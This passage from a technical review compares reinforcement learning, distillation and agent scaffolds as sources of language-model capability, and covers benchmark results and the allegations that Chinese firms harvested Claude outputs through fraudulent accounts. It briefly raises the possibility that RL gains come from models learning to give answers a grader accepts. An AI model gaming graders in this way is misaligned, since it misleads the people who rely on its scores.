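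Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues. According to Sun and colleagues, ProRL found that RL could extend what a model can solve on tasks where the base model did poorly, especially puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions. They object that such evidence often comes from training on large mixtures of tasks, which makes it hard to tell how a model acquired a new strategy. Manufactoria avoids this problem, but it is very unlike most work people want done.

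### A little help from a teacher

A teacher can also supply the first successes. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the model first attempted each training problem 256 times, showing which ones it solved easily, rarely or never. A teacher then wrote worked solutions for 20 to 43 problems that the model solved rarely or had just failed to solve. The model trained on these solutions with SFT, then on problems of suitable difficulty with RL. Cai and colleagues repeated this cycle three times on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

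The training raised pass@256 on three mathematics tests by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had left unsolved. The total number of unsolved problems fell by only 188, so the trained models failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved.

There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. For one model, Cai and colleagues count 86 unsolved problems, but the model's reported scores imply 53. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek trained specifically to reason, solved only 16.7% of the 2024 AIME problems in 256 attempts, compared with 46.7% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Perhaps the test setup cut the DeepSeek model's long answers short or failed to recognize them. If so, some of the apparent gain could come from learning to give answers that the grader accepts.

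The experiment also didn't test a model that got the teacher's solutions but no RL. It shows that the combination works, but the new ideas may have come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model distilled from a stronger one beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried.

### Combining skills the model already has

New abilities are often new combinations of old ones. A model that can calculate f(x) and g(x) may still be unable to calculate f(g(x)), which requires using the result of one calculation in the other. Lifan Yuan and colleagues studied this case in 2025. *Select and Improve* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that RL can teach a model to combine elementary skills it already has.

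*Select and Improve* itself got a less favourable result. It trained two models by SFT on short algebra exercises, but included chains of two exercises for only one of them. It then trained both with RL on chains of three to five. Only the model already trained on chains improved, although the other had all the separate skills. This is probably because a model with no experience of chaining almost never completes a chain of three correctly, so it earns almost no reward.

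Shorter chains may therefore be a better place to start. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. Models trained by RL on these pairs did better on chains of three problems than models trained on the separate problems.

Sun and colleagues found that a model could combine programming skills well without training on combinations. They used RL to train it to write simulations of a bouncing ball, with separate exercises for features such as gravity or a moving container. The model then solved 60 to 70% of problems that combined two features, up from almost none before RL. It still failed nearly every problem that needed a new kind of insight, such as recognizing a starting position that makes the ball repeat its path forever. They suggest that skills combine well in programming because combining two features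 mostly means merging two pieces of code.

### What changes inside the model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked at the model's internal activity instead of only its answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into thousands of features, each tending to respond to something recognizable. They used the same features for the base model and every checkpoint saved during RL, so they could see which ones RL strengthened.

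Du and colleagues found that RL mainly strengthened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's features for paragraph breaks, mathematical symbols and the start of a new step. When they artificially strengthened the same features in the base model, its score rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% it reached through RL. The grader accepted a right answer only if it was in the required format. When they ignored the format, the base model scored 27.5% and the RL model 30.8%, so most of the measured gain came from formatting answers correctly.

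They also took 29 school mathematics problems that another 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. It succeeded in 23.5% of attempts on average, so these problems were not at the edge of its ability. Even if they were a random sample of the gains from RL, this result would be compatible with up to about 10% of those gains coming from new abilities.

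Longer training did produce a real improvement. After 2,000 more steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Another comparison separates easy problems from harder ones:

| | School problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base model with worked examples in the prompt | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| After RL | 76.0% | 61.4% |

A few examples in the prompt improved results nearly as much as RL did on the school problems, but only about a third as much on the competition problems. The rest of RL's gain on the competition problems might come from better reasoning or from existing ability that examples can't bring out.

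All of this evidence comes from very small models. Du and colleagues found similar formatting features in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their causal tests on those models were inconclusive. Small models can gain a lot from writing their answers in the right place, so formatting may explain much less of RL's effect on large models.

### What pass@k measures

Pass@k at large k can reward lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Models guess better than that, because a flawed calculation often narrows the answer to a few plausible numbers. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that the measure therefore mixes ability with chance, and that a base model's catching up at large k needn't reflect reasoning.

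To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On the school math test GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME the figures were five of six and four of six, excluding one unclear case. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Luck thus explains some successes but probably not the whole result, though the AIME check covered very few problems.

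Researchers have not agreed on a value for k. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends 2 to 32 attempts, to limit the effect of guessing. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found that beyond a certain number, more attempts rarely solved new problems, so a large k gives a fairly stable list of problems a model can't solve. But the choice of k can change which model scores higher. In the two-problem example, a researcher who stopped at k = 32 would report that RL had improved the model at every k tested.

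*Beyond Pass@k* proposes counting the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. In the example, the base model solves both problems at a threshold of 1% and neither at 50%, while the RL model solves one of them at both thresholds. The measure shows both that RL makes the model more reliable and that it narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

Reliability matters a great deal in practice. Suppose RL raises the success rate on a software repair from 1% to 90%. The base model would need 229 attempts to match the trained model's chance of producing a correct patch in one attempt. At 130,000 tokens per attempt, that is about 30 million tokens. If good automatic tests can identify a correct patch, the only drawback is the expense. But a user who asks for legal advice has no such tests, so 229 conflicting answers are useless. For that user, the trained model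 has an ability that the base model lacks, and the difference compounds over a task with many steps.

This also blurs the line between sharpening existing abilities and adding new ones. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time, so it writes the whole proof once in ten billion attempts. If RL with credit for each step raises every step to 90%, the model succeeds 35% of the time, although the base model already got each step right in a tenth of its attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would include the right answer given an astronomical number of attempts. "Within the base model's reach" therefore has to mean within some practical number of attempts.

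### When each result appears

The sharpening result appears when a model already solves some of the training problems, is rewarded only for the final answer, and trains for a fairly short time on familiar subjects such as school and competition mathematics. RL then has many existing successes to reinforce. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, using 32 attempts per training problem instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but not enough to beat the base model.

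New abilities appear when a model has help reaching its first successes and training continues long enough to build on them. Partial credit, closely related easier problems and a few solutions from a teacher have all provided that help, though none works every time. An earlier SFT stage can supply a missing skill, as in *Select and Improve*, but Bansal and colleagues found that it could also turn a gain in pass@32 into a loss.

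The result also depends on the starting model. On all three tests in Cai and colleagues' experiments, ordinary RL without a teacher raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 by 5 to 24 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 10 to 18. A researcher who had tested only one of these models could have reached either conclusion, depending on which one they tested.

These experiments also used little RL by commercial standards. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run generated at most 3.8 billion tokens, while a single step of Xiaomi's training of MiMo-V2.6-Pro used about 3.3 billion. The experiments therefore don't show whether much more RL would eventually make a model outperform its base model at large k.

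## Distillation in experiments and in competition between companies

RL can build only on the model's own successes, but in distillation a stronger model can supply solutions that a weaker one would never find. But distillation needs a better model to copy, so its value for general capability depends on how many resources a student needs to match its teacher and whether the student can surpass it.

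### Three ways of learning from a teacher

Suppose a model repairing Astropy has written "First I will" and the next token can only be "read" (the code), "run" (the tests) or "delete" (the file). The table gives the probabilities for the teacher and two possible students, along with two measures of how far each student is from the teacher.

| | read | run | delete | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
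| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Undecided student | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Committed student | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

The simplest method is SFT on text the teacher has written. If the teacher wrote "run", the loss is −ln of the student's probability for "run", which is 1.05 for the undecided student and 2.53 for the committed one. The developer needs only the text, so this works with any model that answers questions over the internet. But one sampled word gives little information about the teacher's preferences, and the student needs many similar examples to learn that "read" would have been just as good.

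A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match all of them at once. The loss is then the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ p_T ln(p_T / p_S),

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for a token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Training on sampled text has the same target in the long run, as Thinking Machines points out. Its average loss is the forward KL plus a constant (0.78 here) that no student can reduce. Forward KL is large when the student gives a low probability to something the teacher often does. The committed student scores worse on it because it almost never runs the tests.

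In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher scores, and the average loss is the reverse KL,

Σ p_S ln(p_S / p_T).

Reverse KL is large when the student often does something the teacher would rarely do. The undecided student now scores worse, because it deletes the file 30% of the time. The committed student is penalized little for neglecting the tests, since it seldom writes "run" and so is seldom corrected there. Reverse KL tends to make a student adopt one of the teacher's habits rather than a weak mix of all of them. It also saves compute, because the teacher only has to process the student's text, and unfinished attempts are as usable as finished ones.

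### When copying saves compute in pretraining

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured what a teacher is worth during pretraining. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' token probabilities. The fitted law for the student's loss has the form

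L_S = L_T + m × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ,

where L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens used for distillation. The factor m stands for a longer expression that compares the teacher's loss with the loss the student would have reached by ordinary pretraining. The teacher's size and training data matter only through L_T. The law's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses.

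A better teacher lowers L_T but raises m, because its predictions are harder for the student to imitate. Past a certain point the second effect outweighs the first, so a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

Whether distillation saves compute depends on whether the developer has to train the teacher. Suppose a developer distills a teacher with 7 billion parameters into a student with 1 billion, using 100 billion tokens. By the usual rules of thumb, training the student takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and running the teacher over the text takes 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. If the developer also has to train the teacher, on 140 billion tokens, that adds 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The same total compute could pretrain the student in the ordinary way on 1.3 trillion tokens, thirteen times as many as were used for distillation.

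When Busbridge and colleagues counted all the compute used for a teacher toward a single student, ordinary pretraining always produced a better model than distillation. They consider this unsurprising, because training a model directly on text should fit the text at least as well as training it through a second model. Distillation did better when the teacher already existed or would be used for many students, but only up to an amount of compute that grew with the size of the student. Beyond that amount, ordinary pretraining caught up. This could explain why some earlier developers had reported better models from distillation and others worse ones.

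The law covers only prediction of web text, where the student could learn everything the teacher has learned by training on enough text of the same kind. A teacher that has gained abilities through RL is a different case, because without distillation the student would need its own RL training.

### Teachers trained by reinforcement learning

DeepSeek compared these alternatives in its 2025 report on R1, a large reasoning model. After more than 10,000 steps of RL, a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME competition and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. After SFT on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, the same base model scored 72.6% and 57.2%. The student's size mattered less than the teacher. Thinking Machines gives AIME scores of 55.5% and 69.7% for students with 7 and 14 billion parameters trained on the same number of examples from R1,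 so even the smaller one beat the 32-billion-parameter model trained by RL.

The comparison leaves out the compute used to train R1, which gained its skill through RL on a base model about twenty times larger than the 32-billion-parameter student. The result fits the evidence that RL works better when it starts from a stronger model. A large model could discover ways of reasoning that the smaller one didn't find on its own but could learn from examples.

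The Qwen developers later compared RL with on-policy distillation. Both started from a model that had already learned from a teacher's text. Thinking Machines reproduces their figures, in which GPQA-Diamond is a test of graduate-level science:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's text | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| SFT, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
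| SFT, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than RL on both tests and took 1,800 GPU-hours, a tenth as many as RL. Those hours almost certainly don't include training the teacher, since RL on the small student alone took far more.

Thinking Machines' own experiment is often cited as a replication, but its compute figures are for a different comparison, between on-policy distillation and more supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The company first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples of a teacher's text, after which the model scored 60% on AIME. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with more SFT would have taken 2 million examples and 9 to 30 times as much compute as on-policy distillation. The multiple is 9 if the teacher's text is already available and 30 if the compute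 to generate it is included.

The company didn't do the longer SFT run, so the saving is based on an extrapolated curve. It also did no RL for this comparison, and assumed from Qwen's numbers that RL would take about as much compute as the longer SFT run. The 70% result came from using Qwen3-8B as the teacher, a finished model of the same size as the student, although the compute estimate allows for a teacher with 32 billion parameters. The experiment therefore confirms that on-policy distillation can move an existing skill into a model of equal size with little compute, but it isn't a second measurement of the tenfold advantage over RL.

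### Where on-policy distillation fails

A student model may learn nothing from a teacher with better scores. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried two mathematics teachers with the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. One was a copy of the student that had gone through RL. The other was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family that hadn't had that RL but scored slightly higher. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to the first teacher and didn't improve at all with the second.

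They then reversed the roles and used the RL-trained copy as the student. With its own earlier version as teacher, it lost everything it had gained from RL. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, it fell to almost the same level, even though this teacher was slightly better than the student at the start. The student is rewarded only for agreeing with the teacher, so it can become more like a better model and still get worse. Li and colleagues infer that the two unimproved teachers reasoned in nearly the same way and differed mainly in how well they did it.

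The successful teachers in these experiments had capabilities that were new to the student and reasoned similarly enough to it. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by the share of the sixteen most probable tokens that the two models had in common. This overlap rose from 72% to 91% in a successful run and hardly changed in failed ones. When the two models were too different, results improved if the student first went through SFT on 200,000 of the teacher's answers before on-policy distillation, and the advantage lasted throughout training.

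Long attempts are a harder problem for on-policy distillation, which worked best with a limit of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens per attempt. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable late in the run, and the instability began at the end of the attempts and spread towards the beginning. Li and colleagues also had the teacher take over partly finished attempts from the student. The teacher's success rate was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. When the teacher can't rescue an attempt, its guidance on how to continue is probably poor too.

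They used only attempts that ran past 16,000 tokens, many of which may have gone wrong early, so the decline may be less steep for ordinary attempts. Xiaomi's experience also suggests that distillation can still work when attempts are long. MiMo-V2.6-Pro kept its score on long software tasks through on-policy distillation, although its attempts in RL had averaged more than 110,000 tokens. But the model had already learned those tasks, and preserving a skill over such lengths is easier than teaching one.

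Another weakness of distillation is that the gains soon run out. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training*, found that a student trained with on-policy distillation improved quickly, then levelled off or got worse, especially if the teacher came from a different model family. RL was slower but kept improving the student. Simply adding the two losses didn't help, since performance still fell late in training.

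Their alternative keeps the reward from RL and uses the teacher only to decide which tokens of a successful attempt should get the most credit. If the teacher gives one token four times the probability the student did, and another the same probability, the method divides these ratios, 4 and 1, by their geometric mean, 2, to get weights of 2 and 0.5. Failed attempts get the ordinary RL penalty, so the student never learns to imitate the teacher in attempts that led to a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues report higher pass@1 and pass@k than with RL or distillation alone, including across model families.

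### Teaching oneself

A developer without a stronger model can use one model as both teacher and student, giving the teacher extra information. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming software, did this for its Composer 2.5 model. The teacher gets a hint about the desired behaviour, and the student learns to behave that way without the hint.

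Self-distillation can lower accuracy when the teacher's extra information is the solution to a problem. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tested five models trained to reason at length. On three sets of competition problems, self-distillation lowered average accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms, equivalent to a fall from 60% to about 50%. Accuracy fell most on long attempts, where these models usually gain the most, and it fell further when the teacher had more information that the student lacked.

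Kaur and colleagues trace the damage to the points where a model might stop and reconsider. A teacher that has been given the solution can reach the answer without checking its steps, so it assigns low probability to tokens that begin a check or a change of direction. The student learns from these probabilities without having seen the solution, and it ended up checking and backtracking less, even after adjusting for the length of its answers. A larger teacher caused the same problem when it had the solution, while ordinary on-policy distillation without the solution improved the models. Cursor's method avoids the problem, perhaps because a hint about style doesn't remove the need to search for an answer.

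### Passing the teacher

Some of the student models that Busbridge and colleagues trained predicted text better than their teachers. Their formula can't represent this, because it predicts a student's loss by adding a positive amount to the teacher's loss. A student can outperform a weak teacher if it has more parameters or learns from more text, since it may average out some of the teacher's errors. But such a student gains little from its teacher, and with enough text, ordinary pretraining would have worked at least as well.

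The more important form of distillation uses several teachers. According to Hugging Face, leading developers have found it hard to use RL to make one model good at everything, because skills from one stage of training fade during the next. DeepSeek and Xiaomi therefore use specialist teachers, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten. These specialists are usually the same size as the student and start from the same base model, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that a good teacher reasons like its student but has learned something the student hasn't.

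The combined model can be more broadly capable than every teacher without outperforming any teacher in that teacher's own field. If a mathematics specialist scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in programming, and a programming specialist scores 50 in mathematics and 90 in programming, a student that scores 88 in both has a higher average than either. This is progress in general capability, and a task that needs both skills no longer has to go through two models. But distillation only combined skills that RL had already created.

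A weaker model may also help train a stronger one if RL has given it a skill the stronger one lacks. Plain imitation would transfer the weaker model's faults along with the skill, as in the reversed experiment. In principle, a developer could instead reward the strong model according to how RL changed the weak one. If RL had raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.3 in the weak model, the signal for that token would be ln 3, or about +1.1, regardless of the probability the strong model already gave it. The strong model would then be trained towards the improvement RL made, not towards the weak model's general level. This works only if the same change is right for both models, which is doubtful where the stronger one already has a better method.

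A distilled student can also go through RL itself, as Xiaomi's small Qwen model did. Distillation then lets the student skip the early part of RL, when successes are rare, but any advance beyond the teacher has to come from the later part.

### The allegations against Chinese developers

Distillation also happens without the consent of the teacher model's owner. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the companies allegedly used resellers who ran large networks of accounts.

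According to Anthropic, MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted examples of programming and tool use. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards for RL. When a new Claude model came out during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The accusations grew during the year. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy. Two days later, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It attributed another 12 million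 over 14 days in July to DeepSeek, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Anthropic also named Xiaomi. If Xiaomi trained MiMo on Claude's output, its detailed account of the model's training stages omits that source of data.

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot declined to comment on the American advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*, and National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model 'distillation'* reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not immediately respond. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times, reported that China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. There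 is some support for the point about American companies. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a claim that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in concluding that their progress depends on its models. It bases the attributions on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from partners, none of which outsiders can check. Even if the attributions are right, they show only that the companies collected the data, not how much it improved their models. When American officials said that Moonshot had used distillation to build its Kimi K3 model, researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft'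 by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) replied that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

The American advisory also gets its dates wrong by listing GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so GPT-5 could have helped only with later versions of DeepSeek's models. The error doesn't refute the broader charge, but it makes the list a poor guide to which models DeepSeek used to train each of its own.

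### How much data this was

Anthropic doesn't give the length of the exchanges, so the table uses an assumed 2,000 tokens of usable output for each. It compares the total with the 27 trillion tokens of text used to pretrain MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Tokens at 2,000 each | Share of 27 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (February report) | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.001% |
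| Moonshot (February report) | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.03% |
| MiniMax (February report) | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.1% |
| Alibaba (May to July) | 151 million | 302 billion | 1.1% |

At about 2,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges in the February report total about 32 billion tokens, or 0.12% of the pretraining text. The share would be 0.03% at 500 tokens per exchange and 0.6% at 10,000. In all three cases, the companies still had to pretrain their own models.

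Later stages of training use far less data than pretraining, and the quantities are large by comparison. Sixteen million exchanges are twenty times the 800,000 R1 examples that turned a Qwen base model into a strong reasoner, though DeepSeek's 150,000 are less than a fifth of that number. Alibaba's alleged total is about a sixth of the 1.9 trillion tokens that the K2 Team used for mid-training. These comparisons may overstate the amount of data, because an agent may need many exchanges to complete one task. If a software repair takes fifty exchanges, MiniMax's 13 million cover about 260,000 repairs.

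A customer of a closed model usually gets only text, which allows SFT but not on-policy distillation with the teacher's token probabilities. In The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic says the most valuable text is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new protections had cut the amount of harvested data by 90 to 99%.

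### What the lag of open-weight models can show

Most of the accused companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that such models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

If followers copied the leaders, we would expect a short lag, since a student can learn from a model only once that model is available. For example, the advisory says that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 in July, so Fable 5's output could have entered only the last stages of K3's training.

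But the lag would also be short if the followers had learned from published research, hired experienced staff and done their own RL on similar tasks. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and others publish their methods in detail, so they also learn from each other. Measuring the lag by release dates makes followers seem closer than they are when a closed model has spent months in internal testing, as some may do. A developer that tunes its model to well-known benchmarks can also seem to have caught up in general when it has caught up only on those benchmarks. No one has measured how long the lag would have been without distillation.

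Anthropic's new protections could provide some evidence of whether Claude's output was essential to the followers. If it was, their models trained after October 2026 should fall further behind, especially in programming and tool use. The test will be imperfect, because developers can use other closed models or, as Tom's Hardware notes, buy records of other people's conversations with Claude.

Between companies, distillation mostly spreads abilities that another company developed. If a company relied on distillation entirely, its models would stop improving soon after their teachers did. Within one company, distillation contributes to the frontier, because a developer that trains a dozen specialist models by RL needs it to combine them into one broadly capable model. The experiments include no clear case of a student that went well beyond all its teachers in their own fields through distillation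 alone.

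## Comparisons of the same model with different scaffolds

Running the same weights in two scaffolds can give very different results or nearly the same ones. On one set of puzzle games, the results differed by 36 percentage points between scaffolds. In some software tests, switching scaffolds changed about as many results as rerunning the same scaffold.

### The loop and its parts

The basic loop runs the model's commands and returns the output. A fuller scaffold for the Astropy repair might first prompt the model for a plan. The model would then search for the misleading error message, read the results, save a note about which file seems to be at fault, edit that file and run the tests. If a test fails, the loop continues. The scaffold determines what information the model has when it makes each decision.

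A long task eventually fills the context. The scaffold can manage this by dropping the oldest messages, having the model replace them with a summary (compaction), or keeping notes in files. Some scaffolds also run several attempts at a task and use a judging step to choose between them. For software, the judging step can run tests, while other work usually needs another call to a model. A scaffold can also divide the work among several agents with separate contexts, and some agents may review the others' work.

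### Memory on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Humans can solve all of them, and the score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with human players. In September 2026, the foundation behind the test ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the non-public games:

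| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long histories. Astra did better at the lowest effort setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest with the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter also used 49% fewer tokens on the combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both scaffolds.

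OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold deleted Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

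ARC Prize uses the Standard result to compare models because every company's model gets the same minimal interface, whereas the Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between their Standard scores, 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

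OpenAI objects that it trains and sells its models with their reasoning retained, so a uniform interface may handicap some models more than others. The Standard harness is better for ranking models, while the Provider Adapter shows more of what these weights can do. ARC Prize also prefers the Standard harness because it thinks a general AI should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down. Other companies' models can also gain from a different scaffold. TNW reports that one built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from a score of 30.2% to clearing every level.

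### Search, judging and several agents

Memory made Astra's attempts shorter, but many scaffolds improve results by using more compute. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes one. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. Land, an independent researcher, generated up to 29 candidate answers per problem. Some came from a text version of the grids, some from a picture, and some from programs the model wrote. In each of three judging calls, a model then read all the candidates' reasoning and picked two answers.

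Land's system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per task in early February 2026, the highest verified score at the time. GPT-5.2 alone had scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, so the system scored 20 points higher at about twenty times the cost. Land also used Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.2 produced 21 of the 29 candidates and did all the judging, so this is close to a same-model comparison.

The judging step mattered because the models often agreed on the same wrong answer to the hardest problems. On the public problems, judging got seven more grids right than a majority vote would have, and it accounted for 13% of the total cost. Checking whether each candidate's reasoning was logical didn't work, since a wrong rule can fit all the examples. Having the models refine their answers repeatedly made the results worse because it left fewer different ideas to choose from.

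In Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a coordinator splits a research question into several lines of work, each with an agent that can search the literature, write and run code, or ask for a proof. Reviewing agents check these agents' reports and send them back for correction. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) report in *AI co-mathematician* that the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, had scored 19%.

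The scaffold's organization may not account for all of those 29 points. Epoch AI, which ran the tests, normally gives a model a Python interpreter and a limit on tokens. The co-mathematician had up to 48 hours and no token limit, and could call Gemini Deep Think, a system that reasons for longer. Only a comparison at equal compute could show how much of the gain came from dividing and reviewing the work rather than from using more compute.

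Some gains clearly depended on the tools. On a separate set of problems, the co-mathematician turned a question about tilings into a logic problem that existing software could solve, while Gemini alone attempted a much harder theoretical proof. Review sometimes failed, either because agents revised a flawed proof until the reviewer could no longer find the flaw, or because the agents and the reviewer never reached agreement and the reasoning got worse as they argued.

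A scaffold can also transfer skill from a stronger model to a weaker one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. With the best of these, it outscored the larger GPT-5.4, which had no scaffold, on all four benchmarks. This resembles distillation, except that the teacher's skill ends up in code instead of the student's weights. The scaffolds helped most where a fixed procedure could do much of the reasoning.

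### Several models in several scaffolds

Testing a scaffold with only one model can't show whether the scaffold is good in general or happens to suit that model. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting messages and listings. Average scores ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across scaffolds.

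The share of the variation attributed to each depends on which models are included. The shares below are calculated from the published scores. The first column covers the eleven models that ran in all five scaffolds, and the second covers the best four.

| Source of variance in the scores | Eleven models | Best four models |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 96% | 15% |
| Scaffold | 0.4% | 47% |
| Particular pairing, including chance | 4% | 39% |

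The choice of scaffold matters far less than the difference between a weak model and a strong one. But among the strongest models, whose average scores were within four points of each other, the choice of scaffold mattered more than the choice of model. Much of this effect came from Claude Code, where GPT-6 Astra scored 55.4%, compared with at least 62.4% in each of the other scaffolds. Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2 scored slightly higher in Claude Code than on average.

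Several ShellBench researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the scaffolds tested, but their finding that scaffolds score about the same hardly favours it. The strict grading is a bigger concern. On the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but 331 failed only because they didn't name the files they had used. GPT-6.1 Sol failed this way in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw, so some differences between scaffolds reflect how an agent reports its work.

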